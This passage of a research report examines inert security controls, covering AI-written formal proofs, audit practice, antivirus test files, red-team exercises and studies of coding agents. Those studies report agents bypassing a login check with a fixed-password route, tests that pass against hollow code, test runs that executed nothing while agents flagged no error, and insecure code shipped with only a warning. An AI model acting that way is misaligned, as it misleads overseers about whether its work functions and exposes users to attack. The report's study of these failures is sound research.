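The 1.9% doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs, because the test looks for a reference to a named condition. It rejects a useful postcondition written directly in the code and accepts a named condition that is always true. The model was also following its instructions, since the prompt's example had no postcondition. The example instead listed expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. As Vempaty and colleagues say, the problem is using verifier acceptance as the measure.

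Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to the specification, but on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak to exclude wrong answers. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative number, so a function that always returns 0 satisfies it.

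For a permission check, the equivalent would be a specification that allows administrators to delete invoices but has no rule for anyone else. One remedy is to write a negative test for the specification by turning the postcondition into runnable code and confirming that it rejects wrong answers.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

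The work started with OSS-Fuzz's existing fuzzing harnesses for these libraries. Anthropic wrote the expected outcome of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, a proof checker, and its small trusted core checked them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 harnesses. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

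- The program is a single-threaded file with all its libraries built in.
- It runs on a RISC-V processor that behaves like the mathematical model of one.
- Linux also behaves like its model.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Some guarantees therefore apply to patched code, so a company using an older copy of a library doesn't benefit from them.

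EconoTimes lists the assumptions in detail but mentions no check for vacuity. Contradictory assumptions seem unlikely to be the problem, because the only restriction on the input is its size. Finding so many bugs is also good evidence that many of the proofs examined real code. The harnesses are a more plausible weak point, because Sheng and colleagues found that some OSS-Fuzz harnesses run very little of the library they are meant to test. A proof that such a harness never crashes would be true but nearly worthless. Measuring how much library code each of the 239 harnesses can reach would show whether these proofs have that problem.

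Like fuzzing, the proofs would expose an inert permission check only if the harness asserted that the code must refuse an unauthorized user. For memory errors, though, a proof covering every input under 64 MB is much stronger than any number of fuzzing runs.

The proofs are about compiled code, so the compiler can't later remove a check from the program they cover. But most phones and servers use Arm or Intel-type processors, and a library compiled for those is a different program, which the proofs don't cover.

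Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved properties closer to access control, including authentication and the secrecy of the keys that two users agree on. It verified the unmodified reference code of the Signal messaging protocol, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and the model of the processor. That is a lot to read carefully, and an error there could make a correct proof irrelevant.

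Code outside the specification can still have ordinary bugs. The compression library lean-zip has proofs for its compression and decompression code, but it still crashed on a 156-byte file whose headers listed an enormous data size. Nobody had verified the code that reads the archive's headers, so no check compared the listed size with the real one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs take little effort, the difficult work has moved to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with that work, but the cases above support their argument. They also credit AI-written models with finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalize one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes.

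One way to test a specification is to put a known flaw back into the code and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that flaw. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this for Signal, using historical bugs. For a permission check, the obvious test is to make it approve every request.

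## Testing and auditing controls in live systems

Tests and proofs usually cover a copy or a model of a system. Finding out whether a control works in the system customers use requires examining that system, and many companies hire outside auditors to do so. Auditors distinguish between whether a control exists, whether its design is sound, and whether it operates in practice.

### Existence, design and operation

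Auditors of companies listed in the US follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the regulator PCAOB, when they examine controls over financial reporting. The standard treats design and operation separately. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect a serious error when operated as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it works as designed and whoever performs it has the authority and skill to do so. For example, a rule that a second manager must approve large payments may be well designed but have no effect because the manager signs everything without reading it.

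Auditors can usually judge whether a control is well designed by asking staff questions, watching them work and reading documents. To judge whether it works in practice, they may also carry it out again themselves, which is called re-performance. The PCAOB ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, and it doesn't accept inquiry alone as proof that a control is effective. However, if the auditor tested the control earlier in the year and the risk is low, asking staff may be enough to cover the remaining months. At Equifax, staff could have answered honestly that the traffic inspection was in place.

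For US government systems, the main guide is NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), from the national standards institute. An assessor has to determine how far a control is implemented correctly, operating as intended and in NIST's words "producing the desired outcome". No inert control could meet the last part of that criterion. The assessor has three methods:

- Examine means to read, inspect or observe something, such as a policy document or a settings page.
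- Interview means to discuss the control with the people responsible for it.
- Test means to exercise something under specified conditions and, as NIST's *Test* defines it, compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

Companies that buy software are more likely to see a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results.

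### How an inert control can pass an audit

Suppose an assessor examines the PostgreSQL database described earlier. An administrator wrote a policy called `own_invoices` but never turned on row security, so every customer's account can read every invoice. Whether the assessor notices depends on which evidence they choose.

| What the assessor does | Result | Reveals the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- |
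| interviews the developer | "customers see only their own invoices" | no |
| reads the company's access policy | the required rule is there | no |
| inspects the database's list of policies | `own_invoices` is there | no |
| inspects the table's row-security flag | the flag is off | yes |
| logs in as one customer and queries another's invoices | the database returns them | yes |

Under NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a basic-level document review checks for the required content and for obvious errors or omissions, so the access policy in this example would pass. NIST also lets organisations choose the most cost-effective methods that give enough confidence, rather than requiring every method for every control. The overview's worked cases date from older versions of the guide, but NIST still allows assessors to use them. An assessor could therefore follow the procedure properly and approve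 a control that does nothing. That conflicts with the aim stated in NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

Financial auditors often do a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the accounts. This resembles testing the attack path, but the transaction is normally honest, so the walkthrough shows that the control lets legitimate business through. The PCAOB advises auditors to ask questions that go beyond the single transaction, which helps if someone asks about other routes.

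Sampling is another weakness. Suppose 1% of a website's pages lack a working login check, and an auditor tests 25 pages at random. The chance of missing all the faulty pages is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to test 299 pages. Sampling made sense when a person had to check each item by hand, but a script can request every page without logging in. For software, this is a better answer than the usual defence that auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls instead of sampling blindly.

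The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the company's general IT controls work. That is reasonable for repeated, identical transactions, since a program handles each one the same way, but less so when requests arrive by different routes. A lockout, for example, may work only in the graphical interface. Auditors may also rely on results from earlier years for an automated control that hasn't changed, but a compiler upgrade can remove a check even when its source code stays the same.

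Backup controls may go untested, because the PCAOB doesn't require auditors to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective. A security auditor who took the same approach would not test an application's own login check if a gateway already blocked unauthenticated users.

### The Delve dispute

The reliability of a type 2 report depends on the testing behind it. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance, in a piece titled *Delve*. The company sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. The writer alleged that Delve produced false evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them, which the auditors then approved without real scrutiny.

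IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the writer also alleged that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended. Others allegedly rated controls as effective when evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

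Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not conduct audits or issue reports. Delve told critics that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

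By then Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways. The Mexican university UDLAP, summarizing a TechCrunch article, reports that Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Delve's chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The admission suggests that some of the audits should be repeated, but it doesn't confirm the allegations of fraud.

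The allegation about dates is easier to check than the rest. An auditor can't know in March that a control will work through June, so signing that conclusion in March would be wrong even if the control did keep working.

Critics of audits often point out that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Clarence Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, argues that customers still stop checking a supplier once they have its SOC 2 report, and that the Delve allegations show how a report can differ from the supplier's actual systems. Chio has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fairly describes how many buyers use these reports.

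The auditing profession uses independence rules to limit conflicts of interest. The PCAOB, for example, requires auditors to be independent and sceptical, and tells them not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. These rules can't remove the conflict, because a firm that fails many clients may lose business. Customers can protect themselves somewhat by reading the list of tests in a type 2 report. If the auditor only asked staff and inspected documents, the report is weak evidence that a control would stop an attack.

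### The antivirus test file

Since the early 1990s, antivirus users have been able to test their scanners with the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character text that most antivirus companies have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), the test file's creators wanted something that a help-desk worker could read out over the telephone. The user types it into a text editor, saves the file and sees whether the scanner reacts.

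If a scanner reacts to the EICAR test file, it is active and files arriving by that route reach it. If it also blocks the file, its verdict is being enforced. Both results apply only to the route tested and the time of the test. A scanner that catches a file saved from a text editor may never check email attachments. AMTSO, an association that sets standards for antivirus tests, therefore has a web page that sends the file through the browser. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* explains that if the download succeeds, the scanner is either configured wrongly or doesn't follow industry practice. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip within a zip, to test whether a scanner opens archives.

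According to AMTSO, the file shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake", not that it is configured correctly or detects any real viruses. Because the file's 68 characters have never changed, a scanner that stopped receiving updates years ago would still recognize them, much as Windows kept blocking the old drivers on an outdated blocklist.

Malware writers have exploited the EICAR test file. One worm began with the same 68 characters, and many scanners identified it as the harmless test file when it first appeared. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition so that only blank characters may follow the text, and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters.

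Scanner makers can also add detection for a test without improving protection. In the 1990s, some reviewers compared products using Rosenthal's Virus Simulator, which produced fragments that resembled viruses. Antivirus companies had to add these harmless files to their detection lists or do badly in the reviews. Their products' scores then mainly showed whether the companies knew about the simulator. AMTSO recommends using the EICAR file only to check installation, which it does well.

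### Scheduled negative tests

NIST's catalogue of controls includes a regular version of the same idea, which CSF Tools' *SI-3* lists as enhancement SI-3(6). An organisation introduces known harmless code at intervals it chooses, then verifies that the scanner detects the code and that the incident is reported. Checking the report matters because a detection doesn't stop an attack if nobody hears about it. However, NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems don't include this enhancement, so an organisation can meet any of those sets without running the test.

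A team can test a permission check in the same way. This script uses two test companies in the live system and an invoice that belongs to company B:

```python
address = "/invoices/2002"
as_owner    = get(address, login=company_b)
as_stranger = get(address, login=company_a)

assert as_owner.status == 200       # page opens
assert as_stranger.status == 403    # access refused
```

The first request and the specific refusal code guard against the test passing for the wrong reason, for instance because the invoice no longer exists. In the PostgreSQL example, company A would receive the invoice, so the second assertion would fail.

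If the script passes, all four conditions hold for this request. The system has refused a real stranger at a real address, using the production settings. But the script can't show which control refused the request, so a broken check behind a working gateway would go unnoticed. It also tests only the route it takes, so it would have missed the Next.js header bypass.

A test result is valid only until something changes, so the interval between runs limits how long a new fault can go unnoticed. An hourly test would find an expired certificate or a disabled rule within an hour, if the fault affects the tested request and someone responds to the alarm.

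### Simulated attacks

Breach-and-attack simulation applies this approach to hundreds of known attack techniques. Commercial tools typically work like this:

1. The operator installs small programs, called agents, on selected machines.
2. An agent imitates one step of an attack in a harmless way, such as downloading a disarmed sample or sending invented customer records to an outside server.
3. The tool records whether the step succeeded or some control blocked it.
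4. It searches the organisation's logs for traces of the step.
5. It checks whether those traces raised an alert.

The separate results help locate a fault. If a step was logged but raised no alert, the evidence reached the monitoring system and was lost after that. A blocked step shows the controls were active, reached and obeyed for that technique, from that machine, on that day, but an attacker who starts on another machine may meet different controls.

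Picus Security, which sells simulation software, publishes results from its own data each year in its *Blue Report*. The 2025 edition drew on more than 160 million simulations from January to June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. Controls blocked 62% of the simulated attacks, down from 69% in 2024. They blocked only 3% of attempts to steal data.

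In the 2026 edition, prevention returned to 69%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. But once the simulated attacker had logged in, controls blocked only 37% of its actions. SecurityBrief US reports that organisations logged 58% of the attacks and raised alerts for 14%. If every alert came from a logged attack, about 44% of the attacks were logged but raised no alert.

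Some of the attacks in that 44% may have already failed, and a security team may reasonably not want an alert for each blocked attempt. In other cases nobody had written a rule to detect the technique, so the control was missing rather than inert. The 44% therefore doesn't measure how many alarms were inert. The report's figures on faulty detection rules are more relevant. Performance issues accounted for 49% of the problems found in such rules, up from 24% in the previous edition. A rule that exists may still alert nobody if it runs too slowly or if the system stops it for using too much computing power.

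The averages also hide large differences between techniques. Controls blocked 1% of attempts to stop a computer from recording the commands typed into it. An attacker who succeeds removes evidence that later alarms need. The low score may not indicate a fault, though, since administrators sometimes change the same setting for legitimate reasons.

Picus benefits commercially if companies worry about gaps in their defences, and organisations that use its software may not be typical. Security companies can also study the published techniques and write rules that detect the simulation, which is the Rosenthal problem again. An operator can reduce this problem by varying the details of each attack. The PCAOB similarly advises auditors to change the timing and type of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

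### What CISA's red teams found

In a red-team exercise, skilled people attack an organisation with its permission and choose their own route. They can combine small weaknesses in ways that no scripted test covers.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs these exercises and publishes some of the results. CISA (2023) describes one at a large critical-infrastructure organisation with a "mature cyber posture". According to OODA Loop, the team first tried to get in and stay hidden, then in a second phase tried to provoke a response from the organisation's staff and technology.

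The team gained lasting access and moved between sites in different parts of the country. The organisation didn't detect the team in either phase. The second phase, when the team was deliberately noisy, is more informative about inert controls, because working alarms may simply not be sensitive enough to catch a stealthy attacker. When noisy behaviour also gets no response, it is much more likely that the alarms, or the people who should answer them, aren't working.

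One control, multi-factor authentication, did keep the team out of one of the sensitive business systems it was trying to reach. This is better evidence that the control works than an inspection of the login settings would be, because the control stopped skilled attackers who had already got past many others.

In a second exercise, at a federal agency in early 2023, the team ran a long simulation of a foreign government's attack without warning the defenders, then worked directly with them. CISA found that the agency relied too much on looking for known signs of attack, which made it harder to notice other techniques. Tests with familiar signatures would have missed this weakness.

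CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, describes a red-team exercise that another critical-infrastructure organisation had requested. The organisation relied heavily on software that watches individual computers for malicious behaviour and had little protection at the network level, as Reed also notes in *Insights from CISA's red team findings and the evolution of EDR*. The software blocked an early phishing attempt and raised an alert, but the defenders neither read the alert nor responded to it.

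These three cases can't provide a failure rate, and CISA probably chooses to publish cases with useful lessons. A red team also needs only one successful route, so it leaves many controls untested. Its findings describe what the team saw during the weeks of the exercise, and the organisation may change its systems soon afterwards.

Testing can also put the live system at risk. In the 2024 exercise, CISA's team first got in through a web shell, a hidden program for controlling a server, that another company had left behind after an earlier security assessment. Managers therefore have reason to worry about tests on production systems. But a separate copy may have different settings, certificates and network connections, which are where many inert controls fail. A reasonable compromise is to run harmless tests on the live system continuously, and to limit riskier ones with agreed boundaries,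 close supervision and a check that the testers have removed everything they installed.

### Rules that require live evidence

Some regulators have started to ask for more than documents. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, began piloting a process called 20x in 2025. The first pilot covered low-impact services, and a second, for moderate-impact services, ran into 2026. Providers show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", largely through automated checks that they repeat regularly, instead of writing a long description of every control.

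Automated checks shorten the time a control can be off before anyone notices, and they show whether a setting is still active much better than a yearly screenshot does. But many of them only read settings, which may not match what the system does. A daily check of the Windows settings window that showed randomization as on would have passed every time. The program that collects the settings can also fail and report no problems, so it should report how many machines it examined, just as a good release gate counts the checks it ran. Adding scheduled negative tests would cover more of the four conditions.

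The European Union has put more emphasis on simulated attacks. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team attacks the firm's live production systems using the methods of attackers likely to target it. Detailed rules from 2025 require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks and to be kept secret from most of the firm's staff. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review it together.

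The authorities oversee these tests and confirm that the firm carried them out as required. This partly answers the objection that the audited company pays its examiner, although the firm still pays for the test and can sometimes use its own staff as attackers. The long interval between tests is harder to defend, because a failure as long as the one in Equifax's traffic inspection could start and end within it. The annual tests might catch such a failure, but only if one of them sends something through the inspection device that the device should detect.

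## How often AI-written code contains inert controls

Many studies have found vulnerabilities in AI-written code, but security benchmarks usually don't show whether the cause was a missing control or an inert one. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested 12 coding agents on 186 real-world tasks. When SWE-Agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of its solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. An attack on an insecure solution succeeds whether the agent left the control out or wrote one that did nothing. A few studies from late 2025 and 2026 distinguished the two cases, at least in part.

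### Rate limiting that no agent connected

In March 2026 DryRun Security, a company that sells tools for reviewing code, published a test of three coding agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini with 2.5 Pro. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, each agent built a website for tracking children's allergies and a multiplayer racing game. The prompts described the features but gave no security guidance. The agents submitted their work in 30 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), 26 of which contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun's own tool found 143 security issues in total.

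Every codebase defined rate limiting, but no agent connected it to the application. In JavaScript, the fault might look like this:

```js
const limitGuesses = rateLimit({ max: 10 });

app.post('/login', logIn);
// connected version: app.post('/login', limitGuesses, logIn);
```

The program creates a limiter but sends login requests to `logIn` without passing them through it. As with the swapped Flask decorator, a test that called `limitGuesses` directly could pass.

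The racing game had a similar problem with its login check. All three agents wrote a correct check for ordinary web requests, but none attached it to WebSocket connections, which stay open so that a browser and a server can exchange messages in real time. A WebSocket connection begins as a web request to switch protocols, and servers often handle that switch in separate code that ordinary middleware doesn't cover. Whether to count the check as inert or missing is a judgement call, since it works elsewhere and no agent wrote one for WebSockets.

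Both patterns appeared with every agent, which suggests they weren't flukes. But DryRun tested only six finished codebases, and the published totals don't show how many of the 143 issues involved a control that existed. The allergy website also had nine issues before the agents added any features, so the agents evidently started from existing code. If the rate limiter was part of that code, the agents failed to connect a control they hadn't written.

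DryRun has a commercial interest in the results. In its announcement, as published by TechIntelPro (2026), it emphasizes that Claude left the most unresolved high-severity flaws, but that ranking means little with two applications per agent. DryRun also argues that its own product traces whether middleware is attached, while scanners that search for known bad patterns don't. This is a sales pitch, but a correct, unattached limiter does contain no bad pattern to find.

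Agents leave other kinds of code unconnected too. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents built a reusable software library and a demonstration page, and the tests examined only the page. One agent using a GPT model gave the page its own copy of the code. The researchers made the library's functions do nothing, and all 29 tests still passed. When they did the same to a library that Claude had properly connected, 12 of the 29 tests failed. An agent may also fail to notice that its tests didn't run. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave agents an outdated test command, and in 64 of 80 runs at least one attempt at testing ran no tests. Claude Code flagged none of these attempts as an error.

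### Rate limiting that no agent wrote

Tenzai, a company that sells an AI hacking agent, got a different result in December 2025. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each built the same three applications, and that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting applications. Tenzai's own summary, on the conference website AppSec Day Israel (2026), gives the total as 70.

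In the agents' code, Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection (where an attacker slips database commands into a form) or cross-site scripting (where an attacker plants code in a page that other people view). But login rate limiting, security headers and protection against forged requests were "nowhere to be found". Tenzai stresses that in almost all cases the agents "didn't even try" to implement these controls, rather than implementing them badly.

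Neither DryRun nor Tenzai included security advice in its prompts, so such advice can't explain the difference. Tenzai specified each application's requirements and technology in detail, while DryRun had its agents add features one pull request at a time, apparently to existing code. The agents and model versions also differed. Tenzai used code scanners and attacked the running applications, and people verified every finding. An outside attack gives the same result whether a limiter is unconnected or absent, but Tenzai also examined the code, so its statement that the agents hadn't tried to add one is probably reliable. The two studies suggest that an agent given no security instructions will often leave logins without a working rate limit, but they don't show whether to expect an unconnected limiter or none at all.

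For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Amplifying, 2026), Ong and Vikati had two agents build a web application 12 times and ran 33 attack scripts against each result. Twenty rapid failed logins never triggered a limit in any of them. Ong and Vikati take this to mean that the agents added little protection beyond what the prompt requested. That seems likely, but a rate limiter that was written but never connected would have failed the same test.

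Ong and Vikati's results for controls that the prompt did request are closer to the question. The agents had to build applications that accepted only CSV and JSON uploads. In two of Claude's three sessions with the Next.js framework, the finished application accepted a Windows program. Next.js has no ready-made handling for such uploads, so the agents had to set it up by hand. With FastAPI, a Python framework that supplies more of these parts, both agents validated uploads and met 92–96% of the stated requirements, compared with 73–75% on Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of that gap to protections that FastAPI provides automatically, which gives agents fewer chances to leave a control unconnected.

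In July 2026, Xint, an automated security-testing service from the company Theori, published a larger study, announced in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026). Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports that the study covered 27 small applications that AI models wrote from scratch and one large content-management system that an AI had restructured to make it more secure. The study counted 434 vulnerabilities. The most common type, at 21%, let someone overload the server, for example because the application had no rate limits or did not cap the length of a list. Most of these seem to come from missing controls.

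Authorization flaws made up 28% of the large application's vulnerabilities, compared with 11% in the small ones. Xint hypothesizes that a rule such as "users may edit only their own posts" is easy to apply in one place, but a large application needs it at hundreds of addresses and a few are always missed. In such a case the control exists and works on most paths. However, the comparison rests on a single large application, which had a long history before the AI rewrote it. Xint also describes the study's 434 findings as proven exploitable, but states in the caveats that it checked them against the source code without running live attacks.

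### Vulnerabilities in 200 live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such flaws arise. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent designs and writes it. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Claude Code and the app-building platform Lovable, and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit and had written at least 90% of the commits and of the code. Of the web applications among them, 984 were online, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

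Four AI auditing set-ups examined each application and produced 11,150 raw reports. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 2,125 candidates. A validation agent then traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287. Two researchers reviewed these independently and agreed on 1,186 vulnerabilities, in 182 of the 200 applications. They rated about two thirds of these as high or critical severity.

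Two researchers read the code, its commit history and the comments around it to find out how each vulnerability arose, and identified eight "failure modes". Deng and colleagues didn't sort these by whether a control was present, so the last column of this table is this report's interpretation of their definitions and examples.

| Failure mode | How the flaw arises | Vulnerabilities | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
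| Hidden security rules | the code breaks a security requirement that nobody stated | 658 | mostly missing |
| Demo-oriented design | the agent builds something that only has to look right in a demonstration | 174 | mixed |
| Incomplete change propagation | the agent protects some parts of the application and not others | 110 | mostly inert |
| Function-fix side effects | the agent weakens or bypasses a control to get rid of an error | 100 | mixed |
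| User-dependent security | the agent leaves a step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | mostly missing |
| Forgotten obligations | temporary or unfinished code goes live | 50 | mixed |
| Hallucination | the agent relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | inert |
| Insecure instructions | the agent follows an unsafe instruction | 9 | mostly weak |

Incomplete change propagation is the same fault as DryRun's WebSocket gap. In one application, the agent wrote a check for API keys (passwords that programs use) and attached it to a new group of addresses, but eleven older functions stayed open to anyone. Agents also do the reverse, adding a new route that bypasses a check the rest of the application enforces. Some of the 110 cases could count as missing controls rather than inert ones, depending on whether anything in the code indicates that the unprotected path is covered.

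The hallucination cases are few but fit the definition of an inert control best. In one, the agent tried to encrypt stored secrets with a function called `createCipherGCM`, which Node.js doesn't have. The call failed, but the error handling let the application keep running without effective encryption. Such cases are rare because an invented function usually breaks something visible and someone fixes it during development. Only the mistakes that cause no obvious error survive.

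The mixed categories include controls that are missing, controls that can be bypassed, and controls that are inert. One application had a note in its login code to add password verification later, and until then it logged in anyone who supplied a known email address. That control is missing, although a visitor sees a normal login form. In another, the agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password, which left the original check in place but easy to bypass. A third used a function called `encrypt` to encode access tokens in base64, which anyone can reverse without a key. That step is inert because removing it would make almost no difference to an attacker.

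On this reading, 123 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (10%) fall in categories that mostly involve inert controls, and 730 (62%) fall in categories that mostly involve missing ones. If every case in the three mixed categories were inert, the inert share would rise to 38%. The share could be even higher, because the hidden security rules include failures to enforce checks on the server. If an application checks permissions only in the browser, an attacker can skip the check, so the control exists but provides no protection.

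All these figures are shares of vulnerabilities, not of controls. Deng and colleagues didn't count the controls that worked, so we can't tell from their data what fraction of the controls an agent writes are inert. An agent that wrote hundreds of working controls and left one other unconnected would have the same count as an agent that wrote only one control and left it unconnected.

### Repeating the work with other prompts and models

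To see what might prevent these flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the vulnerabilities and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature again and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The baseline was OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline. Each set-up was run three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs.

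| Change from the baseline | Flaw returned, all 210 runs | Flaw returned, 30 runs on incomplete propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 54 (26%) | 4 |
| add a security-hardening skill | 25 (12%) | 1 |
| ask for code "ready for production" | 23 (11%) | 1 |
| ask for well-structured code | 48 (23%) | 2 |
| ask the agent to review its changes | 50 (24%) | 3 |
| give detailed technical instructions | 96 (46%) | 9 |
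| use a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 (40%) | 6 |
| use a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 (26%) | 6 |

Giving the agent a security skill, a set of reusable instructions it can load, cut the number of returning flaws by more than half, as did a short request for production-ready code. But forgotten obligations returned in 6 of 21 runs with or without the skill. Asking for production-ready code reduced that to 3, perhaps because unfinished code conflicts directly with the request.

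Detailed technical instructions made the problem much worse. Based on the agents' logs, the researchers think the agents followed these instructions literally and used less of their own judgement. Switching to a stronger model helped a lot when moving from Luna to Terra, but made no overall difference when moving from Terra to Sol.

The experiment provides less evidence about inert controls specifically. It left out hallucination, which is hard to reproduce, so only ten of the 70 targets came from a category made up mostly of inert controls. A drop from 4 runs in 30 to 1 could easily be luck. The 26% isn't a rate for everyday work, because every task was one in which an agent had already made the mistake. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and set-up, the three identical runs gave different results, so one secure result is weak evidence that an agent will handle the same task securely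 next time.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back (21%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes the same behavior, including a comment that the code was highly insecure for a real application. A reviewer can at least learn from such a comment that the control is missing, which an unconnected limiter doesn't reveal.

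*SPLASH* (2026) reports that a capable model can often spot a weakness in its own code when asked to review that code for security. But asking for a review barely helped in the replay, probably because Deng and colleagues' prompt asked for a general review and didn't mention security. They recommend that an agent's software block the task from finishing while a known risk is unresolved, which would turn the agent's warning into a control.

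### Models that find the right check and misuse it

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to measuring inert and missing safeguards separately. The researchers built 145 programming tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the vulnerable code and asked a model to write a replacement from a description that mentioned no attack. They then tested the replacement's normal behaviour and ran an actual exploit against it. Depending on what else the model could see of the project, 38–50% of the results worked normally but were open to the exploit.

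Yu and colleagues labelled the reasons, and a piece of code could have more than one label. Of the code that worked but was exploitable:

- 44% lacked a suitable safeguard from the project.
- 13% left out a general defence that needed no knowledge of the project.
- 19% resembled insecure code that the model had seen elsewhere in the project.
- 16% didn't use a safeguard that was available.
- 10% called a safeguard and was still exploitable.

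The last group is the closest to inert controls, but it probably overcounts them because it would also include safeguards that run but are too weak. Code that ignores an available safeguard is usually missing a control, although a reviewer who knows the project has a permission check might assume the new page uses it.

When the researchers used methods designed to show the model security-related code, cases without a suitable safeguard fell from 20.6 to 12.3 per 100 attempts, but cases where the model ignored or misused a safeguard rose from 10.7 to 21.3. Misuse alone rose from 4.0 to 9.4. The overall share of exploitable code barely changed. Helping a model find the right check may therefore replace some missing controls with inert ones, which are harder to spot.

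In one example, any logged-in user of OpenEMR, a medical records system, could amend a patient's record. Yu and colleagues showed models the permission rule the page needed and collected 18 attempts. Twelve were secure, but four others checked the permission only after the program had processed the request, too late for a refusal to stop it.

The researchers also ran coding agents that could explore the whole project. The agent came across the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, mainly because it was looking for code that would help with the feature. It named a security concept in only 9% of its searches. In 41% of the runs where it did find the safeguard, the agent didn't use it.

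### Comparison with human-written code

None of these studies shows that AI makes inert controls more common, because none has a matched group of human programmers. Xint acknowledges this. Deng and colleagues report general industry figures alongside their own but warn against comparing them directly, because the data and methods differ too much. In Yu and colleagues' tasks, the projects' original code had the vulnerability too. People also wrote the inert checks in Apple's and GnuTLS's libraries years before coding agents existed.

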